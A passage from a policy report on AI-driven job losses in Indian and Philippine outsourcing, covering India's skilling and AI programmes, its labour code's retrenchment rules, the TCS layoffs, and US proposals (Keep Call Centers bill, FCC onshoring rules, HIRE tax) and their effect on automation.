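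The roadmap names no lead ministry and no budget for the Talent Mission. Neither the labour ministry's list of measures in December 2025 nor Modi's in February 2026 mentions it, which suggests the government had not set it up by then. Parts of the plan, particularly fellowships and computing, overlap with programmes that already had funding. In August 2026 NITI Aayog was still calling for a major overhaul of training, this time with apprenticeships, better career guidance and programmes tied to outcomes, as Business Today's *NITI Aayog calls for overhaul of India’s skilling system* (2026) reported.

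### The IndiaAI Mission and training

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years. A parliamentary committee published the breakdown in Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026):

| Purpose | Billion rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
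| Computing power | 45.6 | 44% |
| Developing Indian AI models | 19.7 | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | 19.4 | 19% |
| Skills | 8.8 | 9% |
| Applications | 6.9 | 7% |
| Datasets | 2.0 | 2% |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Overheads | 1.0 | 1% |

The computing money subsidises access to graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. The original target was 10,000 chips, and the mission had more than 38,000 by early 2026. Spending has been slower than the five-year plan set out. The February 2026 budget gave the mission 10 billion rupees for FY27, about half of the plan's yearly average.

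The skills funding is mostly for future specialists. It supports graduate, postgraduate and doctoral students, and pays for laboratories in smaller cities that offer basic data and AI courses. A laid-off tester might attend one of these courses, but the mission was not designed around laid-off workers.

For existing workers, the main programme is FutureSkills PRIME, a website run by the IT ministry and Nasscom that offers courses in AI and nine other technologies. According to the labour ministry, more than 1.85 million people had signed up by December 2025, and 337,000 (18%) had completed a course. The ministry also counted 320,000 people as "enrolled/trained" in AI and data analysis, which includes people who started a course but didn't finish it. The Star reported in April 2026 that about 168,000 people had been trained in AI courses.

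These figures don't include how many people got or kept a job as a result. Qualifications alone may not help much, since only 8.25% of India's graduates work in jobs that match their qualifications, according to official data in Business Today's *Only 8.25% graduates in jobs matching their degrees* (2026). Some of the others studied the wrong subjects, but many would still be overqualified for the available jobs if they earned another certificate. Shantanu Rooj, who runs the training company TeamLease Edtech, told Storyboard18 that India already has enough training and that "the challenge is conversion into jobs".

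### A committee on services jobs

The February 2026 budget proposed the official study of AI and jobs that MPs had been asking for, to be carried out by a High-Powered "Education to Employment and Enterprise" Standing Committee. The committee is supposed to recommend ways to increase growth, employment and exports in services, and to assess how AI and other new technologies affect jobs and skills. The government hopes it will help India win 10% of the world services market by 2047.

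NITI Aayog had formed the committee by April, and its members included four state chief secretaries and the heads of eight central ministries and departments, according to KNN India's *FISME Joins NITI Aayog Panel To Bridge Education, Jobs And Entrepreneurship Gap* (2026). NITI Aayog's chief executive, Nidhi Chibber, chaired its first meeting on May 22. Education21's *First meeting of the High Powered ‘Education to Employment and Enterprise’* (2026) describes a general discussion of youth employment, training and new technology, and mentions no decisions. The committee does not appear to have published any findings since.

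The committee's membership may limit what it learns about layoffs. Education21 lists five industry bodies, including Nasscom, but no trade union. The four member states are Andhra Pradesh, Bihar, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh, which leaves out Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru. The committee could still do useful work by asking suppliers for their project records, but some Nasscom members would have to agree to share figures that embarrass them.

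Other parts of the same budget assumed that services jobs would grow. The Ministry of Education listed new "content creator" laboratories for animation, visual effects, gaming and comics in 15,000 secondary schools and 500 colleges. Generative AI can already do some of the work in those fields, and the committee meant to assess such risks had not yet met.

### Incentives for data centres and GCCs

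The same budget gave a tax exemption until 2047 to foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. It also simplified the tax rules for GCCs. A GCC sells its services to its own parent company, so tax officials often dispute whether the price is fair. Under the new "safe harbour", officials accept the price if the centre declares a profit of at least 15.5% of its costs. The budget also opened this arrangement to much larger centres than before.

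These rules make India more attractive to multinationals, but companies can benefit from them without hiring anyone. NITI Aayog hopes GCCs will move into higher-value work, according to Business Today's *India has 1,700 GCCs employing 1.9 mn professionals* (2026). The numbers in that headline are the same as Nasscom and Zinnov's for FY24, so they don't show whether GCCs have kept hiring since AI tools improved.

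States compete for the same investment. Karnataka's GCC policy, adopted in 2024, aims to attract 500 new centres and create 350,000 jobs by 2029. It offers help with rent, recruitment and interns' pay. The target of 700 jobs per centre is plausible given the national average of about 1,100. But Karnataka alone would need to add 70,000 jobs a year, while Nasscom and Zinnov's forecast implies 100,000 to 150,000 a year for the whole country.

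### What a dismissed IT worker can claim

India replaced most of its labour laws with four codes on November 21, 2025. The Industrial Relations Code governs "retrenchment", which means dismissing a worker for any reason other than misconduct, with exceptions such as retirement and the end of a fixed-term contract. A worker retrenched after a year's service is entitled to a month's notice or a month's pay, plus 15 days' average pay for each year of service. The employer must pay another 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker within 45 days.

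In India, a laid-off worker who earned 100,000 rupees a month and had worked for eight years would receive about 400,000 rupees in compensation, a month's notice, and 50,000 rupees (roughly $540) from the reskilling fund. Philippine law gives a redundant worker about twice as much compensation for each year of service. The worker in India can spend the reskilling money on anything, but it would not cover much serious retraining. The Star interviewed a laid-off worker who had paid around 200,000 rupees for a 12-week AI course.

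The strongest protection in the code does not apply to IT companies, even those with half a million employees. It requires factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers to get the government's permission before they retrench anyone. An employer should ordinarily dismiss the most recently hired person in a job category first, but it can depart from that order if it records a reason.

Only people who are legally "workers" have these rights. The code includes people who do technical, skilled, operational or clerical work, so most programmers and call-centre staff should qualify, whatever they earn. It excludes mainly managerial or administrative staff, and supervisors paid more than 18,000 rupees a month. Even new engineering graduates earn about 29,000, so the pay limit excludes almost every real supervisor in the industry.

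Courts give more weight to a person's daily work than to the job title. In 2022 a Chennai labour court ordered TCS to reinstate an engineer with back pay because the job had been technical, although the company argued that it was managerial. TCS had dismissed the engineer in 2015, and few people can wait seven years for a ruling. Those who resign under pressure have a weaker claim, because a voluntary resignation is not retrenchment and they would first have to prove that the company forced them out.

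### How officials and unions responded to the TCS cuts

TCS announced its cuts before the new codes took effect, when an older law with similar rules on notice and compensation applied. The Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), a workers' group in Pune, had already complained that TCS was delaying the start dates of about 600 experienced recruits. The central labour ministry called TCS to an August 1, 2025, meeting about that complaint, and NITES asked the ministry to act on the layoffs too. The IT ministry said it was monitoring the situation. In Karnataka, an IT employees' union complained about the layoffs to the state labour department.

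That autumn NITES alleged that TCS had forced about 2,500 people in Pune to resign. TCS called the claim inaccurate. The Pune labour office summoned the company for a hearing in November, but neither the central nor the state proceedings are known to have reversed the programme. TCS's headcount kept falling until the end of the year.

The central ministry had limited power because state governments enforce the retrenchment rules at private IT companies. The unions were also weak. Under the new code, a union needs at least 51% of a workplace's workers as members to become the sole negotiator, and otherwise needs 20% for a seat on a negotiating council. Indian IT unions are far below both thresholds at the large suppliers. By contrast, the Australian union that got Commonwealth Bank to withdraw 45 job cuts could take its case to a tribunal within weeks.

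TCS nevertheless seems to have paid many people more than the legal minimum. It recorded a restructuring cost of 11.35 billion rupees for July to September 2025. If all of that went to the roughly 6,000 people it had let go by then, they received about 1.9 million rupees ($21,000) each on average, or 19 months' pay for someone who earned 100,000 rupees a month. If the cost also covered later departures, the average would be lower. The company may have paid more to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, or because many of those leaving were senior.

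Official figures on dismissals would make the next dispute easier to judge. In 2024 Karnataka renewed the IT industry's exemption from a law that requires written workplace rules, on condition that companies set up grievance committees and report dismissals and other disciplinary action to labour officials. The state could publish totals from those reports and require companies to also report retrenchments and any resignations they request.

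### Can India create the jobs by building AI?

Modi wants India to be among the world's top three AI powers, and told ANI that the country's AI start-ups would create "millions of high-quality jobs". The parliamentary committee's report repeats an official expectation that AI will add 4.7 million new technology jobs by 2027. The industry added 135,000 jobs in FY26, and at that pace it would need about 35 years to add 4.7 million. NITI Aayog's optimistic scenario adds about half that many by 2031.

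Data centres will provide few of these jobs. India's technology industry employs about 19,000 people for every $1 billion of annual revenue. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh. Spread over ten years, the investment is $1.5 billion a year, which would support about 28,000 people at that ratio. Large data centres usually have a few hundred permanent staff. Even if this one had 2,000, that would be only a fourteenth of the 28,000. Construction would employ thousands more, but only for a few years.

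The $15 billion is investment, not revenue, and much of it will be spent on imported chips. It is also Google's money, so India does not have to give up services jobs to get it. The comparison matters more for public money, such as the incentives Andhra Pradesh offered Google. Priyank Kharge, Karnataka's IT minister, put these at 220 billion rupees, more than twice the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. If the centre creates 2,000 permanent jobs, that would be 110 million rupees ($1.2 million) per job. Kharge represents a rival state and party, and Andhra Pradesh expects many more jobs at suppliers and at companies that use the centre.

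Model development also creates few jobs. The IndiaAI Mission has 19.7 billion rupees over five years for Indian models. If it spent all of that on engineers at a hypothetical 2 million rupees a year each, it could employ fewer than 2,000, about 0.03% of the technology industry's workforce. India may still want its own models for security, or for languages that foreign companies neglect. NITI Aayog also argues that local computing and data would keep researchers from emigrating.

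The government says most of the new jobs will come from using AI throughout the economy. Modi told ANI that AI would help doctors, teachers and lawyers serve more people, and cited a dairy cooperative that uses AI to advise 3.6 million women farmers on their cattle. PIB, the government's press office, said in February 2026 that official measures "make certain" that technology generates new employment.

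The best evidence for this view is India's history. NITI Aayog recalls that Indian workers went on strike against computers because they expected typists and filing clerks to lose their jobs. India later built a software industry that now employs millions. But those jobs depended on foreign clients who needed people to write code, and many of the clerks would not have been qualified for them. The precedent is good evidence that new work can appear, but weaker evidence that it will appear in time for the people displaced.

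Forecasts of economic growth are less helpful. The brokerage Equirus expects AI to raise productivity in finance, IT and professional services, which make up about 23% of India's output, according to IANS's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026). That would increase GDP, but a company can become more productive by employing fewer people, and LimeChat offers its Indian clients a way to do this.

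Domestic demand would also have to grow a lot to make up for lost exports, because the technology industry earns only about 22% of its revenue at home. If exports fell by 10%, domestic revenue would have to rise by about 36% to keep the total unchanged. Indian customers pay less for the same work, so each dollar they spend supports more workers. A smaller rise might therefore be enough to preserve employment, though probably at lower wages.

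## US proposals to restrict offshore call centres

Congress and US regulators can affect outsourcing jobs in the Philippines and India faster than the governments there can, because most of the Philippine industry's clients are American and the United States is the Indian industry's largest foreign market. Since July 2025, US politicians and officials have proposed penalties for moving call centres abroad, limits on the calls that phone companies can send overseas, and a tax on payments to foreign suppliers. None of these measures is in force.

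### The Keep Call Centers in America bill

Senators Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 on July 29, 2025. Kristen McDonald Rivet, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a House version two weeks later. Both bills are still in committee, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page for the act.

The first part of the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would penalise companies for moving call-centre work abroad. It would apply to employers with at least 50 call-centre employees, not counting most part-timers, that send at least 30% of a centre's or unit's volume overseas. They would have to notify the labour secretary 120 days in advance or pay up to $10,000 for each day of violation. The secretary would then put them on a public list for up to five years. A company could get off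 the list by bringing the jobs back, or by changing its contract so that the supplier does the work in the United States.

Companies on the list could not get federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years. A company that already had an award would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the money it had received. After 12 months, when the penalties would total 99.6% of that money, the agency would cancel the award. The secretary could waive the ban to protect national security, American jobs or the environment. A company with no federal funding would lose little except its preference in bidding for government contracts. Separately, all call-centre work under new federal contracts would have to be done in the United States.

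The law would take effect a year after its enactment, and the listing penalties would apply only to moves made after that. A bank with 5,000 workers in Manila could keep them and hire more there as it grew, as long as it didn't transfer American work to them.

The second part would also affect existing offshore centres. At the start of each conversation, a worker abroad would have to disclose their location and tell the customer about the right to speak to someone in the United States. If the customer asked, the company would have to transfer them immediately. A company that used AI would have to disclose that too, and offer a transfer to a person in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce these rules. It could exempt some businesses from disclosing a worker's location, but not from disclosing the use of AI.

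These rules protect people who buy for themselves or their households, so they would not cover much of the support that companies give to business customers, such as the small firms in the study of the GPT-3 tool.

### The FCC's proposals for phone and internet companies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone, cable and satellite companies, proposed its own rules on March 26, 2026. The FCC (2026) announced that all three commissioners had approved the proposal. It appeared in the Federal Register on April 23, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), and the period for public comments and replies ran into June. The FCC does not appear to have adopted final rules since.

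The central proposal in the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) is a cap on the share of customer calls that a provider's foreign workers can handle. The draft leaves the percentage blank, but the FCC asks whether 30% would be appropriate. It also asks how providers would respond if workers in the United States had to answer at least 30%, 50% or 75% of calls. A 30% minimum would let companies send 70% of calls abroad, so the eventual cap could be strict or fairly loose.

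Calls involving passwords, social security numbers, or bank or card details would have to stay in the United States regardless of the cap. This rule could take more work from offshore centres than the cap would, because customers often call to pay a bill or reset a password. Workers abroad would also have to be proficient in "American Standard English", tell callers that they were outside the country, and offer to transfer them to an American centre. Transferred customers could not be made to wait longer than those who reached an American centre directly.

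The rules would cover providers of phone, mobile, cable and satellite television services, including the internet access that they or their affiliates sell. Banks, retailers and most other clients of Philippine centres would be exempt. But the FCC also asks whether its control of American phone numbers would let it apply the same rules to any company that uses one at a foreign call centre.

### The HIRE bill's tax on outsourcing

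Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, announced the Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) bill in September 2025 and introduced the current Senate version on October 6. It has been in committee since, according to BillTrack50. McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments (but questions remain)* reports that an attempt to pass the proposal by unanimous consent failed. EisnerAmper, an accounting firm, warns that an unrelated immigration bill is also called the HIRE Act, which has caused confusion about whether Moreno's bill is advancing.

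The *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would charge American companies a 25% tax on payments to foreign people or companies for services that benefit consumers in the United States. Companies could deduct neither the payments nor the tax from their taxable profits. At the 21% federal corporate rate, a deductible payment of $100 now costs a profitable company $79 after tax. Under the bill it would cost $125, an increase of 58%. The revenue would go to retraining, apprenticeships and grants to states.

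The tax would affect India more broadly than the call-centre proposals, because it covers any kind of service. Payments to a company's own foreign subsidiary would count, so the tax would apply to GCCs. The bill includes services that benefit American consumers "indirectly", which makes its reach uncertain. An engineer in Hyderabad who maintains an American bank's mobile app would probably fall under it, but one who maintains a factory's payroll system might not. The text would need updating, because it applies to payments made after December 31, 2025.

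### What the November 2026 elections change

All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats, who won control of both houses in the November elections, will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. That helps the Keep Call Centers bill, which has Democratic lead sponsors in both houses. Moreno will be in the minority, so the HIRE bill will need Democratic support to advance.

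Opposition to outsourcing now crosses party lines. *Bill to Curb Outsourcing Introduced* (2025), from the CHRO Association, an American group for human resources executives, describes Moreno's bill as a sign that Republicans are moving away from their traditional alliance with business. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, and most need 60 votes in the Senate.

The elections matter less for the FCC, which can adopt rules without a vote in Congress and whose Democratic commissioner, Anna Gomez, supported the proposal. A lawsuit may be a bigger obstacle. In some 25 paragraphs of the proposal, the FCC asks whether it has the authority to regulate companies' use of foreign call centres, and a phone company that disliked the final rules could sue on the grounds that it does not.

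### Which provisions favour AI

If a rule stops a company from sending calls to Manila, the company can use an AI agent instead of hiring Americans, unless the rule also restricts AI. Only the Keep Call Centers bill clearly restricts AI.

| Provision | Effect on offshore workers | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill: notice, public list and loss of federal support | Discourages new moves abroad | Favours AI, because automating a centre triggers no penalty |
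| Senate bill: disclosure of location, and transfer | Reduces the calls they keep | None directly |
| Senate bill: disclosure of AI, and transfer | May preserve some of their work | Reduces the calls it keeps |
| FCC: cap on foreign-handled calls | Forces work out of offshore centres | Favours AI |
| FCC: sensitive calls stay in the United States | Removes a large category of work | Unclear |
| FCC: disclosure and transfer | Reduces the calls they keep | Favours AI, because the rule covers only workers abroad |
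| HIRE bill: 25% tax and no deduction | Raises their cost | Favours AI from American sellers |

The FCC's proposed cap could encourage automation. The draft rule limits foreign workers to a percentage of all "calls to or from customers". Suppose a phone company receives 100 calls, of which workers abroad answer 60 and Americans answer 40. To meet a 30% cap without AI, it would have to move 30 calls to the United States. If calls that AI resolves count towards the total, the company could instead give those 30 calls to an AI agent and comply without hiring any Americans. If they don't count, it would have to automate about 43 offshore calls. The draft customer-service rules also apply mainly to companies that use workers abroad, so a company that replaced all its offshore workers with AI could avoid most of the requirements.

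The FCC says it is not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically, but it does ask whether providers could save on staff by using AI to help handle calls. Its draft rule requires a "customer representative located within the United States" to handle sensitive calls. Taken literally, this could stop an AI agent from resetting a password. Phone companies already automate password resets, so the FCC would probably have to clarify the wording.

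The HIRE bill could make AI the cheapest choice even if American workers remained the most expensive. In the earlier example, trying AI first saved money only if a human contact cost more than $1.67, so it would not have saved money on a $1.50 offshore contact. The bill's 58% increase would make that contact as expensive as a $2.37 contact is today, and trying AI first would then save the client money. A call-centre worker in Ohio would still cost $4 per contact. If the AI company were foreign, however, the tax would also apply to its fees, and the offshore worker would remain cheaper. An Indian start-up such as LimeChat would therefore lose its price advantage over American competitors when selling to American clients.

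Some jobs might still return. American customer service representatives earn about $22 an hour, based on official pay data cited by the FCC. An Indian worker who costs a client $10 to $15 an hour would cost the equivalent of $16 to $24 under the HIRE bill. The top of that range is slightly above the American wage, but an American employer also has to pay for benefits, supervisors and offices.

The Senate bill's right to a transfer works against both AI and offshore workers, and its effect depends on how many customers use it. If an offshore contact costs $1.50 and an American one costs $4, a company pays an average of $2.25 per contact when 30% of callers immediately ask for someone in the United States. The rule gives Filipino workers an advantage over AI if callers reject AI more often, but nobody knows how often callers would reject either. The rule would create some American jobs whether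 companies use AI or offshore workers, because even a fully automated service would need people in the United States to take transfers.

### The case for the rules and the objections

Supporters want to protect American jobs from both AI and foreign workers. Senator Jim Justice said customers should not have to deal with "AI robots" or someone on the other side of the world, according to his office's *Senator Justice, Senator Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Act* (2025). Moreno's argument is mainly about wages. He said his bill would hit companies that hire foreign workers "where it hurts: Their pocketbooks", according to Rediff's *US Senator Proposes Tax On Companies That Hire Foreigners* (2025).

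The FCC's evidence on data security includes AT&T's 2015 settlement of an investigation into call-centre workers. The workers, in three countries including the Philippines, had looked up customers' details and sold them to people unlocking stolen phones. The case shows that offshore staff can misuse data, but not that they do so more often than staff in the US. The FCC also cites $1.3 billion in losses to call-centre fraud in 2023, but acknowledges that a very large share probably came from centres that exist only to run scams.

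The FCC cites surveys in which customers rated phone and internet companies' call centres below every other part of their service, and it quotes complaints about language barriers. But it does not compare foreign centres with American ones, so customers may be unhappy with long waits and unhelpful policies as much as with where the worker is. Carr (2026) nonetheless concluded in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, "It is time for this offshoring to end".

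IBPAP answered that training, technology and management affect customer satisfaction far more than location does. The American Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines and the US-ASEAN Business Council made the same case to the FCC and added that Philippine centres already must meet their American clients' security standards, according to *Protect IT-BPM's global edge* (2026), a Manila Bulletin editorial that supports them. These groups represent companies that profit from offshoring, but the FCC could test their claim by asking providers for satisfaction scores from each site.

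In India the immediate dispute is about visas. Deccan Chronicle's *US Move Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India’s Exports* (2026) reports that the US government has suspended some technology companies from sponsoring workers for green cards, and that the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, said in October that India should prepare for restrictions on outsourcing too. In *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls*, Nambiar (2026) argues that the focus on visas is too narrow and that India should design more of the technology itself as revenue depends less on headcount.

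American buyers object mostly to the cost. In *Press 1 for America*, the law firm Steptoe expects communications companies to face substantial compliance costs. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) calls the HIRE tax a tariff on services and argues that it would raise technology costs because there is no ready supply of trained Americans to do the work. The Communications Workers of America, a union that supports onshoring and whose research the FCC cites, is also dissatisfied and said the agency's plan falls short, according to Fierce Network's *FCC wants to crack down on offshore call centers*.

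### How expected rules can look like an effect of AI

Companies may change their plans before any rule takes effect. In The Straits Times, JC Punongbayan calls it plausible that clients will postpone expansion in the Philippines because of the American proposals, and says economists should study this effect separately from the effects of automation.

Suppose a client is considering a new site in Cebu that would cost *K* to set up and save *s* a year. If the client waits a year to see whether a rule passes, it gives up a year's savings, but with probability *p* it avoids building a site it could not use. Waiting makes sense when

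*p* × *K* > *s*

A 25% chance of a ban makes waiting as good as building for a site that costs $4 million and saves $1 million a year. A client that adds 50 people at a supplier's existing centre has a much smaller upfront cost, *K*, and so less reason to wait. The prospect of restrictions should therefore delay new sites more than small additions to existing ones.

The Keep Call Centers bill could accelerate the offshoring it is meant to discourage. Its listing penalties apply only to future moves, so a company that expected it to pass might send work abroad first. The FCC's cap would not create this incentive because it would cover existing centres as well.

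Companies have continued to expand in the Philippines. Teleperformance, now called TP, opened its 29th site there in October 2026, with more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*, 2026). The Canadian firm NQX plans to add 725 jobs, according to a July report (Newsbytes.PH, *Canadian BPO firm plans P632-M expansion in PH, eyes new provincial sites*, 2026). These expansions rule out a general freeze, but postponed projects rarely make the news.

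The proposals can explain at most part of the slowdown in Philippine job growth in 2025, because the Senate bill existed for only the last five months of that year and the FCC had not yet proposed its rules. They are a more plausible influence in 2026. IBPAP cut its targets that July, partly because clients were taking longer to decide on offshore projects. Worry about the FCC could explain those delays, but so could uncertainty about how many workers clients would need once they adopted AI.

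The reason for losing an individual contract can be just as unclear. Former employees blamed the suspensions at TTEC on the loss of a Verizon contract. The FCC's rules would cover Verizon, which could have been preparing for them, automating the calls or simply changing suppliers.

Suppliers could help separate the effect of the proposals from that of AI by comparing their American phone-company accounts with their British ones. Both kinds of client can buy the same AI tools, but the FCC's rules would apply only to the Americans. If employment fell by 8% on the American accounts and 5% on the British ones after March 2026, the three-point difference would be a rough estimate of the proposals' effect, provided that demand had changed equally in both countries. A decision by the FCC to drop the rules would offer another test, because clients that had only been waiting for the decision should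 then go ahead with their Philippine projects, while work that AI has taken over is unlikely to return.
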